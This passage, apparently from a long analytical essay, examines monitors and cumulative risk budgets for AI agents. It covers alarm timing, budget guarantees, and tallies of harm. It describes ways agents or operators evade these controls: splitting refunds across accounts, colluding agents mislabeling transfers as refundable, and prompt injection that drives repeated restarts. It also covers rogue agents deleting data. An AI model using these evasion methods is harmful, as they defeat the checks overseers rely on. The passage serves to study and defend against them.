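On runs like the sales assistant's 300 messages, the same localization score would measure how well the judge guesses the annotator's convention. An annotator might mark message 31 because the shop has a cap of 30. A judge would then get no credit for naming message 212, which is no better or worse than message 31, or for correctly answering "no particular message." It would make more sense to ask for the longest prefix that is clearly acceptable and the shortest that clearly isn't, and to expect a gap between them.

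Whether this matters depends on what the verdict is for. A developer repairing an agent needs to know which step went wrong, if one did, but a monitor protecting the customer only has to detect when to stop the agent.

### When an alarm counts as timely

A monitor that correctly calls a run harmful after the agent has deleted the database has helped only the person who writes the incident report. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, therefore scored when monitors raise the alarm. Each harmful run in their collection of 9,429 coding runs has one marked step, r, at which the agent first goes rogue. If d is the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm, then

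early intervention rate = (detected rogue runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3) / (all detected rogue runs).

One study tested monitors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. A set of 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, compared with 0.24 for alarms at random moments. On average the patterns raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong, and they also flagged 77.8% of the clean runs. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, given all the steps so far, flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, with an early intervention rate of 0.89.

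The rate leaves out runs that the monitor missed, so a monitor that caught one run in time and missed the other 107 would score a perfect 1. Multiplying the rate by the share of rogue runs detected gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which is 0.89 × 0.954, or about 85%, for the judge and about 20% for the patterns.

The window is also odd at both ends. Suppose an agent deletes a database at step 8. An alarm at step 8 prevents this, because the monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. Alarms at steps 9, 10 and 11 earn the same credit, though the database is gone. An alarm at step 5 earns nothing, though it would have saved the database. Felicia and colleagues count it as a false alarm because nothing had yet gone wrong, which is fair when harm begins at a definite step. When harm builds up, an alarm shortly before the limit is exactly what an operator wants. (The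 late end hardly affects the judge's score, since its typical alarm came at the rogue step itself.)

In *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each of the 1,139 runs has a turn e, when the first sign of danger appears, and a later turn g, when continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the first sign is a notice that some files are critical, and the harm comes when the agent deletes them in bulk without confirmation. A monitor that stops the agent at turn s is on time if e ≤ s < g.

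Sixteen models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of runs on average, and too late in 0.4%. The best, GPT-4o, got 40.7% of runs right, but a right answer also required picking the correct one of 13 kinds of hazard. It stopped the agent too early in 31.1% of runs and too late in 0.7%, so its timing was better than the 40.7% suggests. Every run contains a hazard, so the test can't measure how often a model would stop an agent that was doing nothing dangerous.

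Some early stops were reactions to particular words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, moved from an early stop to a timely one in 115 runs. QwQ-32B, an open model that had stopped early about as often, made the same change in only 27. They take this as evidence that Gemini can follow a developing risk without obvious cues. That may be right, but it also means that those cues had triggered at least 115 of Gemini's early stops.

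The original worry in both studies was that alarms would come too late, but premature alarms turned out to be more common. They are also a bigger problem than balanced tests suggest. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs were rogue, only about 60% of their best judge's alarms would be correct, and 9% of the pattern matcher's.

### What the harmful runs contain

Newer models have since surpassed some of the judges in these studies, so scores might be higher today, but the tests would still contain the same material.

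| Study | What makes a run harmful | Closest of the four ways | Harmless runs for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Access to sensitive data, then an irreversible network action | Harmful combination | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Routine instructions that together serve a harmful goal | Harmful combination | No |
| Li and colleagues | A risk that can take effect turns after it enters | Harmful combination, or one bad step | Yes |
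| Wang and colleagues | One to three mistakes | None: individual bad steps | Yes |
| Felicia and colleagues | A marked rogue step | None: one bad step | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | A warning sign, then an irreversible act | Mostly harmful combination | No |
| Zheng and colleagues (training data) | Exactly one first unsafe action | None: one bad step | Yes |

None of these experiments isolates small harms that add up, or a vague word that comes to apply at some point during a run. Zheng and colleagues' data generator discards any plan without a unique unsafe step, which rules out gradual accumulation. SafetyDrift records only the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has seen, so reading fifty private files counts the same as reading one. PASTABench comes closest, with an autoclave whose pressure builds as it overheats, but the harm there happens all at once, even though the risk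 grows gradually.

The runs are also short, averaging 8.3 steps in SafetyDrift, 9 turns in ATBench, 12.7 steps in StepShield and 24 in HINTBench. With the invented numbers for the sales assistant, harms too small for the checker to notice can't add up to the limit within 20 messages, so most of these tests would end before the problem started.

False alarms are also harder to avoid in longer runs. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to one harmless message in a hundred, and its errors are independent. Over 300 harmless messages, it would stop the campaign with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to make only one error in about 5,800 messages. For short runs, Lin and colleagues sensibly take the highest risk score that each safe run reaches and set the alarm above nearly all of them. But longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so a threshold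 from eight-step runs would probably be too low for a month of messages.

### A test of gradual accumulation

A proper test could use the sales assistant. Experimenters would collect messages that people approve individually, assemble them into campaigns of 1, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 300 messages, and ask a large group of people whether each campaign is acceptable. Each person should judge only one campaign, since judging them in order would be a forced march.

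The experiment would give the share of people who call a campaign of each length pestering, perhaps 5% at 10 messages and 95% at 160. The experimenters should keep the disagreement at the lengths in between, because it marks the borderline region. They should also check that the harm really accumulates. Removing any one message or shuffling the order should leave the share about the same, while removing most of the messages should lower it. If removing a single message changes people's judgments, the campaign contains one bad message or a harmful combination of messages.

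Some long campaigns have to be harmless, such as 300 delivery notices that the customer asked for. Otherwise a simple message counter would get a perfect score. The experiment should still include the counter, alongside three judges that are given only the latest message, the last three messages, or all of them. If the judge given all the messages couldn't beat the counter, there would be little reason to use it.

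Scoring could follow PASTABench's window, with its edges set by the survey. An alarm before the borderline region would be a false alarm, an alarm inside it would be acceptable, and an alarm after it would be late. There would be no points for identifying a single message as the one that made the run harmful.

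## Cumulative budgets

A *cumulative budget* is a fixed limit on the sum of the charges for an agent's steps, where a *charge* is the amount of harm or risk that an accounting system assigns to a step. When the next charge would take the sum over the limit, the system refuses the step or refers it to a person. The cap of 30 messages a month is a simple budget in which every message has a charge of 1. Charges can also differ between steps, so that one pushy message uses as much of the budget as ten friendly ones.

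### The guarantee

Write c(t) for the charge on step t and B for the budget. The gate allows a step only if its charge and all the charges before it add up to at most B. Suppose that no charge is negative and that every charge is at least the step's marginal harm, so that h(t) ≤ c(t). Then, for any run of N allowed steps,

h(1) + … + h(N) ≤ c(1) + … + c(N) ≤ B.

The first inequality holds for the run because it holds for each step. The second is an inductive invariant, like the one for the message counter. The sum of charges starts at 0, and the gate blocks any step that would take it above B. So a budget of B caps the harm of the run at B. The proof works for any number of steps of any size, whether 300 tiny ones or three large ones, and nobody has to say which message turned the campaign into pestering. It covers only the actions that go through the gate.

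In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proves a version of this for agents that make payments, send emails and change databases. Each action uses up an amount of the budget equal to its risk minus the risk of a "safe default", such as saving an email as a draft. The contract fixes the safe default in advance, so the operator can't choose a comparison that makes an action look less risky. An action that is less risky than its default uses none of the budget, but doesn't restore any either. Since nobody knows the true risk, the gate deducts an upper estimate. If there is a 95% chance that *all* the estimates are high enough, there is at least a 95% chance that the total risk stays within the budget.

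This condition is hard to meet over a long run. In a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen divides the permitted chance of error equally among the steps. For a 5% overall chance of error over 300 steps, each estimate can have at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of being too low. If that chance were 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, at least one of the 300 estimates would very probably be too low. One low estimate wouldn't necessarily break the cap, since the estimates for other steps may be too high, but the proof would no longer apply.

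Chen doesn't claim that a budget leads to better outcomes overall. When the gate refuses an action, the agent may have no safer alternative and fail at its task, or it may switch to something worse that the charges don't cover.

### Splitting and combining

An agent, or somebody who controls it, might try to use less of its budget by splitting one action into many small steps. This can't work if the amount deducted for each step is at least that step's marginal harm, because the marginal harms of the steps add up to the harm of the whole action. The amount deducted for each step then has to take account of the steps before it.

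Chen gives a formula that does this. Let E be the agent's exposure so far, such as the dollars it has refunded this month, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for that much exposure. An action that raises the exposure from E to E′ costs

Φ(E′) − Φ(E).

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total charge depends only on the starting and ending exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that Φ(E) = E²/1,000, so that large totals use disproportionately more of the budget. A single refund of $1,000 then uses 1,000 units. Ten refunds of $100 use 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190 units, which also total 1,000. A checker that treated every refund as the first would charge only 10 × 10 = 100 units.

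An operator might still get the lower price by starting several accounts. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an operator who splits refunds across ten new sessions, ten action labels or ten helper agents, with $100 in each. Every account starts from zero, so the formula prices every refund as the first. The paper proposes basing the charge on the combined refunds of all accounts under the same owner's control. Chen's formula alone gives no protection across accounts, and Chen says the contract has to provide it, for example with rolling time windows and rules about related parties.

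The charge for an action should also depend on the actions before it, because some actions are harmful only in combination. If reading a confidential file and sending an email are each charged nothing, the agent can leak the file without using any of its budget. One solution is to record that the agent has read the file and charge the email for the leak it would complete. Another is to charge every email for the most harm that any email could do, whatever the agent did before it. This needs no memory and preserves the guarantee, but it charges a thank-you note as much as a leak, so a budget big enough for one leak would allow only one email.

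Chen's formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the risk depends on the agent's earlier actions only through their total. Chen notes that when the order matters, as it does with the file and the email, an adversary can reduce the charge by rearranging the steps.

### What a tiny step costs

The sorites returns when somebody has to put a price on a single step. The sales assistant's checker can't detect harm below 0.05 units. It might charge message 212 nothing, which amounts to saying that one more message makes no difference. Or it might charge 0.05, the most harm that a message could do without the checker noticing. The table shows what happens with a budget of B = 1. (A shop that wants the total to stay below 1 would set the budget slightly lower.)

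| How the checker sets the charge | Messages it allows | Harm to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds each message down to 0 | All 300 | 3 |
| Rounds each message up to 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Knows the exact harm, 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Rounds the running total up to the next 0.05 | 100 | 1 |

Rounding down violates the assumption behind the guarantee, and the budget never stops the run. Rounding up satisfies the assumption, but the run stops at a fifth of the harm the shop was willing to allow. Rounding up also gives the agent a reason to combine five messages into one long one, which would count against the budget only once.

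The last row uses the same coarse checker but applies it to the whole campaign. The checker rounds the total harm up to the next multiple of 0.05 and charges the increase since the previous message. Message 1 adds a charge of 0.05, messages 2 to 5 add nothing, and message 6 adds 0.05 again. Some harmful messages therefore add no charge, but the guarantee still holds because it requires only that the total charge so far be at least the total harm so far. The rounding error never exceeds 0.05 in total, whereas rounding up each message separately can add an error of 0.04 every time. However, the method requires somebody to judge the harm of a whole campaign on a scale, which may not be possible for some harms, such as undue influence on a person's choices.

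Real designs also round some actions down to zero. Chen sorts agents' actions into seven classes, three of which use none of the budget: reading data, adding records and making payments below a fixed cap. With a cap of $50, an agent could issue 300 coupons for $40 each, worth $12,000 in total, without using any of its budget. Another part of the system looks for fragments of a single refund and might link the coupons, but that protection wouldn't come from the budget.

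### Where budgets work

Budgets work well in *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics from confidential data that Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. A computer adds random noise to each answer, so that the answers reveal little about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A noisy procedure M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

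P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

For ε = 0.01, this means that including one person's record can make any result at most about 1% more likely.

Losses from successive questions add up. Suppose the first question has a loss of at most ε₁ and the second a loss of at most ε₂. The chance of getting answer a and then answer b is a product, so

P(a, then b | D) = P(a | D) × P(b | D, a) ≤ e^ε₁ P(a | D′) × e^ε₂ P(b | D′, a) = e^(ε₁+ε₂) P(a, then b | D′).

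The argument holds even if somebody chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. So 300 questions with a loss of 0.01 each have a combined loss of at most 3, the same total as the sales assistant's messages. A budget of 1 would allow 100 such questions.

A sharper result, called *advanced composition*, gives a total of

ε × √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

for k questions, if the definition allows a small extra probability δ on its right-hand side. With δ at one in a million, 300 questions cost about 0.94 instead of 3. The saving is possible because the noise makes some answers point slightly away from the truth about a person, so the losses partly cancel. Unwanted messages don't cancel in this way. A customer who received 300 of them didn't get a refund of annoyance along the way.

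Privacy loss has several properties that harm lacks. The amount of noise added to an answer determines the loss, so the system knows it before answering, and no judge has to estimate how harmful the answer is. Even a loss of 0.01 counts in full. The definition also covers the worst case over all databases and answers, whatever an attacker already knows. Two answers that seem harmless separately therefore can't reveal more together than the sum of their losses allows. In the case of the file and the email, two steps that each scored zero for harm together caused a leak. But a question with zero privacy loss reveals nothing about anyone, so combining it with other questions reveals nothing more.

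Nothing people later do with the answers can increase the loss, but the harm of a message depends on who reads it, what else happens to them that week and which messages come next.

ε limits how much the answers can reveal, but it doesn't measure how badly a disclosure would hurt the person. Somebody also has to decide whether to allow a total of 1 or 3, and the mathematics only ensures that the system stays within that limit.

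### Fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a budget for groups of agents whose actions nobody can fully undo. In its main example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, it makes sense for every agent to buy at once. Each order is within its cap, but the total far exceeds the exposure the company can tolerate.

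The charge for an order is its *residual loss*, the part of its value that would be lost after cancellations, refunds and other kinds of recovery. In the simulation, the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so an order for $15,000 loses $3,750. Because the loss varies, the system charges its 95th percentile, which is 52% of the value, or $7,800. The admission procedure has three steps:

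1. A trusted program outside the agent's control calculates the charge c from the type and size of the action.
2. The program looks at every account that the action draws on, namely the agent's, its workflow's and the company's. If the amounts already reserved and committed, plus c, would exceed the limit of any account, it refuses the action.
3. Otherwise, it adds c to the reserved amount in all the accounts and issues a reservation, and the agent may act.

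The second and third steps happen as one operation that no other request can interrupt. The program commits the reserved amount if the order goes through and releases it if the agent cancels the order.

Suppose the company's account is at $240,000 and two agents each try to place an order for $15,000. The first order takes the account to $247,800. The second would take it to $255,600, so the program rejects it. If the program only checked the balance, both orders could go through, as with the two agents that read the same message count.

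*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates these two kinds of check. A "preflight" check rejects an action that can't fit in the budget but sets nothing aside for one that can. A reservation sets aside the most the action could use, and the system replaces that figure with the actual use afterwards. If nobody can tell whether the action happened and there is no better measurement, the system counts the maximum as used. Agents often run into this problem, because a payment service can time out after sending the money.

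Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared the budget with checks on single orders. With only the caps and rate limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, or about $600,000. With the budget, they never exceeded it. Without the budget, the ratio grew with the number of agents, because the limits applied to each agent separately.

| Number of agents | Average exposure with checks on single orders, as a multiple of the limit |
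|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

With the budget, exposure stayed near 0.48 times the limit at every size, because the average loss is 25% of an order's value while the charge is 52%, and 0.25/0.52 is about 0.48. The company is therefore safer but leaves about half of its tolerance unused, a milder version of what happens when it rounds every message up.

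In another test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders. The checks on single orders allowed the full amount, while the budget allowed $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer. A "circuit breaker" that stopped all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit did almost as well as the budget when it detected losses immediately, with a final loss of 1.03 times the limit. When detection was delayed by 50 time steps, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit.

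### The cost in useful work

The simplest way to stay within a budget is to do nothing, so the amount of useful work a budget blocks matters as much as the harm it prevents. With a budget equal to the company's tolerance, the agents could place all their routine orders before the price jump, but only 14% of the orders they wanted to place during it. Afterwards, the budget was used up, and even routine orders had to wait until it refilled.

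A company could refill the budget more often, but then an agent can spread its orders across budget periods. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of its orders got through. Deciding whether old charges should count less over time is also difficult.

Other arrangements recovered much of the lost work. When a single misbehaving workflow used up the shared account, only 48% of a legitimate workflow's orders went through. Giving the misbehaving workflow its own smaller budget raised this to 89%. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of the work after the price jump and added $75,000 of exposure. These approvals leave the budget unchanged and come out of a separate allowance that the system records, so an auditor can see which risks somebody chose to take.

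It also helps to count different types of action differently against the budget. A draft order that the agent can cancel and a signed long-term contract have very different residual losses. A budget that reflected this difference allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the face value of all orders, with the same safety. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the types of order were more alike.

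### Wrong prices and shared causes

All these results depend on charging the right amount for each order. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget had nearly the same effect, with the limit exceeded in up to 33% of runs, as one would expect, because the result depends on how many orders the budget allows. In either case, an account that has used its whole budget has an average loss of about 0.96 times the limit, so ordinary variation often pushes the loss over the limit.

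Charges that were four times too high had the opposite effect, and only 5% of the proposed business went through. Overcharging is easier to correct because people soon complain when the system blocks their work, whereas a budget with charges that are too low shows no problem until the losses arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

In another test, colluding agents labeled final transfers as refundable so that they used less of the budget. The agents then moved $1 million and exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Under the proposed defense, the trusted program determines each action's type from the tool's identity, its signed specification and the kind of request it sends. When the program isn't sure, it counts the action as the matching type that uses the most budget. A receipt later confirms what happened.

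A shared cause is more difficult to deal with. Suppose the price jump also makes orders harder to cancel, so the company recovers only 25% of their value instead of 75%. An order with a charge of 52% then loses 75% on average, and an account full of such orders would lose 1.44 times its limit. The agents exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the account showed them within it. Raising the charges as soon as the jump began fixed this, but with a delay of five time steps, the agents still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. With a delay of ten steps, the result was no better than if the charges had never been raised.

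The proof assumes that each order's charge is at least as large as its marginal harm, which becomes false once orders are harder to cancel. The charges still add up to less than B, but their sum is no longer an upper bound on the harm.

Such shared causes are probably common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded agent runs and found that the task, rather than the individual agent, largely determined which outside action an agent took. When researchers had planted the same malicious instruction for agents with different jobs, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. This makes the simulation's assumption more plausible, but the simulation takes its prices from the same model that generates the losses, which real companies can't do.

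### A limit that rises

Some systems track accumulated risk but allow the limit to change. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) defends agents against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Its motivating example is an instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

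RATION uses two kinds of cumulative limit. The first is fixed and comes from the user's request, such as "send at most three emails". The second is a set of thresholds on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. When a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies that threshold by 1.5. If the agent still considers the call necessary, it can propose the call again.

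After six interventions, the threshold is 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, times its original value. If the sales assistant had a threshold of 20 messages and insisted every time, the monitor would interrupt it at messages 21, 31, 46, 68, 102, 152 and 228, and all 300 messages would still go out. The interruptions become rarer as the campaign gets longer, whereas a customer would want them to become more frequent.

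Du and colleagues instead want to interrupt an agent that has followed instructions from someone other than the user, and a second look at the user's request may be enough to return it to the user's task. On one of their tests, adding the rising thresholds to the other rules reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On another, 6.4% of attacks succeeded with or without the thresholds. The fixed limits from the user's request had a larger effect on the first test, reducing successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%. The rising thresholds don't guarantee protection against an agent that is sure it is right. Du and colleagues expect that in ordinary use, the monitor would ask the user instead of the agent.

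### Budgeting the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (TAS), keep the budget fixed and change how they measure a step's risk. Before the agent takes a step, their system generates 200 possible versions of the step's output, scores the risk of each, and calculates a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of the scores. If this average exceeds what is left of a budget of 20, the system rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After a few failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe reply.

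Suppose a step does no harm 99 times in 100 and 100 units of harm otherwise. Its average harm is 1 unit, so a budget of 20 units would allow 20 such steps if each were charged at the average. The average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20 units, so charging that amount would allow only one step.

Pan and colleagues tested the system using the ordinary average instead of the average of the worst cases. The success rate of direct attacks rose from 44% to 70% for an agent based on the open model Llama 3 70B, and from 48% to 78% for one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 agent's rate was 70% with no defense, lower than with the altered system, so the substitution must have changed more than how much of the budget each action uses. The comparison therefore isn't clean evidence for the method.

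TAS also deducts the score of the output the agent actually produced, not the worst-case figure, which it uses only to decide whether to allow the step. If the step in the example usually scored near zero, the budget would hardly shrink, and the agent could take the same risk repeatedly. After 100 such steps, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Chen's gate avoids this gap by deducting the upper estimate.

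Pan and colleagues' rules can also score ordinary actions too high. They treat both "send" and "email" as danger words, so a tool named "send_email" falls into the highest risk class, with a base score of 12. The rules multiply this by 1.8 for sending data and by 1.8 again for an address outside the company, which gives about 39, nearly twice the whole budget. The system then combines this with a language model's score, which may reduce it, but the sales assistant might still be unable to send a single message. On one test with GPT-4o, TAS flagged 36.7% of harmless cases as risky, though this was the lowest rate among the defenses compared.

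### Is the cutoff arbitrary?

Someone can always ask why a budget allows 30 messages and not 31. Timothy Endicott's example of a series of defendants, each of whom has waited a day longer for trial than the last, raises the same question about the law. Endicott's three complaints, as Asgeirsson sets them out, are that vague standards such as "within a reasonable time" treat like cases differently, give officials discretion, and make decisions hard to predict. A fixed limit, such as 180 days, removes the discretion and the unpredictability but still treats like cases differently, since a defendant who waited 181 days goes free and one who waited 180 doesn't.

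The usual reply is that a stipulated limit doesn't have to match a natural boundary. A shop that promises to send no more than 30 messages isn't claiming that the thirty-first would turn its campaign into pestering. It needs a reason to have some limit and a reason to think 30 is within the acceptable range, but not a reason to prefer 30 to 31. Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, to pick a setting and stick to it, has the same structure. The proof of the budget guarantee works for any value of B, so it doesn't require a natural boundary either.

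A limit should fall within the range of cutoffs that reasonable people would choose. If that range is 15 to 60 messages, a limit of 30 is defensible but 300 isn't. The range depends on the setting. In Chen's four test environments, the reserve needed to let through half of what the agents proposed ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so an operator can't just copy another operator's budget.

Within a sensible range, the exact threshold may not matter much. Du and colleagues set their thresholds at the 80th percentile of past runs, the 95th percentile or the maximum, and the share of successful attacks stayed between 1.0% and 1.4% on one test. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 95th percentile is the same as the maximum when a category has fewer than 20 past runs, so two of the three settings may often have been identical. The simulation of the purchasing agents is more informative.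 In it, the risk of exceeding the company's tolerance rose gradually once the budget passed 1.5 times that tolerance.

Endicott's harder objection is that a precise rule can be arbitrary too, if it fails to reflect the reasons for having it. The cap of 30 messages treats 30 delivery notices that a customer asked for like 30 sales pitches, and it would block a thirty-first message warning that a product is dangerous. Endicott therefore thinks a vague standard is sometimes better, because officials can apply it according to its purpose.

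An operator can reduce this problem by limiting total pressure instead of the number of messages, but this requires judging how much pressure each message applies, with all the difficulties of rounding. Or the operator can keep the simple count and let a person approve exceptions from a separate allowance, as in the purchasing example. The exceptions bring back some discretion, but the log records who used it and how often.

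A limit can also creep upwards. If a shop raised its message cap by a tenth every month, reasoning each time that the increase made no real difference, the cap would go from 30 to more than 300 in 25 months. Chen tries to prevent one version of this by fixing the cap on small payments in the published contract, so that it can't grow with the budget. For the message limit, the shop would have to compare each proposed increase with the original cap and its reasons for choosing it.

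## Tallies that never go down

A budget limits how much harm an agent may do, but someone also has to decide how to record the harm done so far. With a cap of 30 messages a month, the limit stays the same and the count resets to zero on the first of each month. In Du and colleagues' monitor, the count of tool calls never fell during a run, but the limit kept rising.

A tally of harm and a budget for it correspond to what differential privacy calls an odometer and a filter, terms that come from *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). An odometer keeps a running upper bound on the privacy lost so far, and a filter determines whether the questions may continue. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) builds an odometer from a series of filters with rising limits. It records when each one runs out, which shows roughly how much privacy has been lost at any moment.

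### Four kinds of tally

The table shows four rules for updating a tally and the final tally each rule gives in two cases. In the rules, c is the charge on the latest step. In the first case, the sales assistant sends 300 messages that each do 0.01 units of harm. In the second, an agent takes 1,000 harmless steps, and a faulty judge charges each of them 0.001.

| Tally | Rule at each step | After 300 messages | After 1,000 harmless steps |
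|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Add c | 3 | 1 |
| Running maximum | Keep the larger of the old value and c | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Decaying sum | Shrink the old value by 2%, then add c | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Latched sum | Decay as above until the agent breaks a stated rule, then stop decaying | 0.5, or 2.4 if the agent breaks the rule at message 100 | 0.05 |

Only the running sum and the running maximum are *monotone tallies*, which never fall. A latched sum becomes a monotone tally when the agent breaks the rule.

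A running maximum, which records only the highest value so far, suits harms that repetition doesn't make worse. Once an agent has read one top-secret file, it is labeled as having seen top-secret material, and reading a second file doesn't change that label. A running maximum is useless for annoyance, because the tally is the same after three hundred messages as after one.

### When old entries shrink

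The decaying sum levels off because its losses grow with its size. If D(t) is the tally after message t, then

D(t) = 0.98 × D(t − 1) + 0.01.

At D = 0.5, the 2% that disappears is 0.01, the same amount the next message adds. Starting from zero, the tally after t messages is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^t), which is 0.43 after 100 messages and 0.499 after 300. The customer has suffered 1 unit of harm by message 100 and 3 units by message 300, but the tally never reaches the limit of 1.

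With a constant charge c and a retention rate γ (here 0.98), the tally levels off at c/(1 − γ). If each message in a campaign does less than 0.02 units of harm, the tally therefore never reaches a limit of 1, however long the campaign lasts.

If the shop lowered the limit to 0.25, the decaying sum would stop the campaign at message 35, and the harmless run in the table would never reach the limit. But a decaying sum measures the recent *rate* of harm. If each of an agent's steps did 0.004 units of harm, the sum would level off at 0.2 and never reach the limit, even though the agent would do 4 units of harm over 1,000 steps.

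It also matters whether the tally decays with each message or each day. Suppose it shrinks by 2% a day and the assistant sends ten messages a day. The ceiling is now 0.1/0.02 = 5 units, and the tally reaches 1 on the twelfth day, at message 113 instead of message 100. If the decay is meant to reflect fading annoyance, daily decay is better, because annoyance fades with time, not with the number of actions the agent takes.

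DreamGuard, a guard by Lin and colleagues, scores how risky a run has become and keeps a decaying average of the scores. At each step the average keeps a fixed share of its old value and takes the rest from the new score. A second average covers only a window of recent steps, so that old evidence doesn't hide a sudden increase. An average can never exceed the highest score that went into it, so a long series of low scores stays low. This is less of a defect than it would be for a tally of single steps, because each DreamGuard score already estimates the risk of the whole run so far. But the network has to detect the accumulation when it produces those scores.

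### When every entry stays

A running sum accumulates the judge's errors along with any real harm. If the judge gives harmless steps an average score of 0.001 and the limit is 1, the tally reaches the limit after about 1,000 steps, and the gate ends the run even if the agent did nothing harmful.

Such a judge doesn't have to be biased against the agent. Suppose it overestimates the harm of a harmless step by 0.002 half the time and underestimates it by 0.002 the other half, so its average error is zero. A charge can't be negative, so the system records 0.002 for each overestimate and 0 for each underestimate, an average of 0.001 per harmless step. The budget guarantee makes this worse because it requires charges that err on the high side.

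A running maximum has the same problem in another form, which computer security researchers call *label creep*. In *information-flow control*, the system attaches a sensitivity label to each piece of data, and anything an agent produces after reading the data inherits the label. The system may then block the agent from sending that output anywhere public. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and one of them, at a random position, reads sensitive data. The label applies from that call to the last, so it covers 10.5 calls on average.

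In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this, without language models, for groups of agents that share a task. They measured the share of tool calls made under the high label. Splitting the work among more agents reduced that share, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. Direct links between agents also helped, because data passed through fewer agents, but every link is another channel to monitor. Even the best arrangement for each task left many calls under the high label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to lower labels.

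Unlike a tally of harm, a tally of evidence can fall, so harmless steps don't slowly push it over a limit. *E-valuator* tracks how much more likely the scores seen so far would be in a bad run than in a good one. If the next score is twice as common in bad runs, the tally doubles, and if it is half as common, the tally halves. The method raises an alarm when the tally reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The chance that this ever happens in a good run is at most α, however long the run (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

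The guarantee depends on knowing how scores are distributed in good and bad runs, which an operator has to estimate from past examples. The tally also measures confidence that the run is bad rather than the amount of harm, so it stays at 1 if each of the 300 messages gets a score that is equally common in both kinds of run.

### Does every agent eventually commit a violation?

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift keeps two running maxima. One is the most sensitive data the agent has seen, ranked as none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials. The other is the strongest tool the agent has used, ranked as reading files, writing files, running code or using the network. A third value records how reversible the latest action was and, unlike the maxima, can go down. Twelve rules assign each combination of the three values a risk level of safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. "Violated"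 requires sensitive data or credentials, network use and an irreversible action.

Because the maxima don't record order, the rules can give odd results. Suppose an agent emails a supplier, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a temporary one. The agent has now seen sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, so the rules classify it as "violated" even though it sent no sensitive data anywhere.

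Dhodapkar and Pishori then treat the risk level as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. They make "violated" an *absorbing* state, one that a run can enter but not leave. From 2,375 recorded steps, they estimated these chances for the next step:

| Current level | Stays there | Moves to a higher level short of violation | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
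| Safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | 0% | 7% |

In this chain, every run ends in a violation if it goes on long enough. A run at "critical" has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so its chance of avoiding one for 50 steps is 0.93^50, or about 2.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the run continues. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to monotonicity. They argue that an unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety because its record can only get worse.

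That inference fails, because a state that can't go down may also never go up. For example, an agent without network access that can read credentials and run code is at "critical" under the twelve rules, but it can never reach "violated", even though its record is as monotone as any other agent's.

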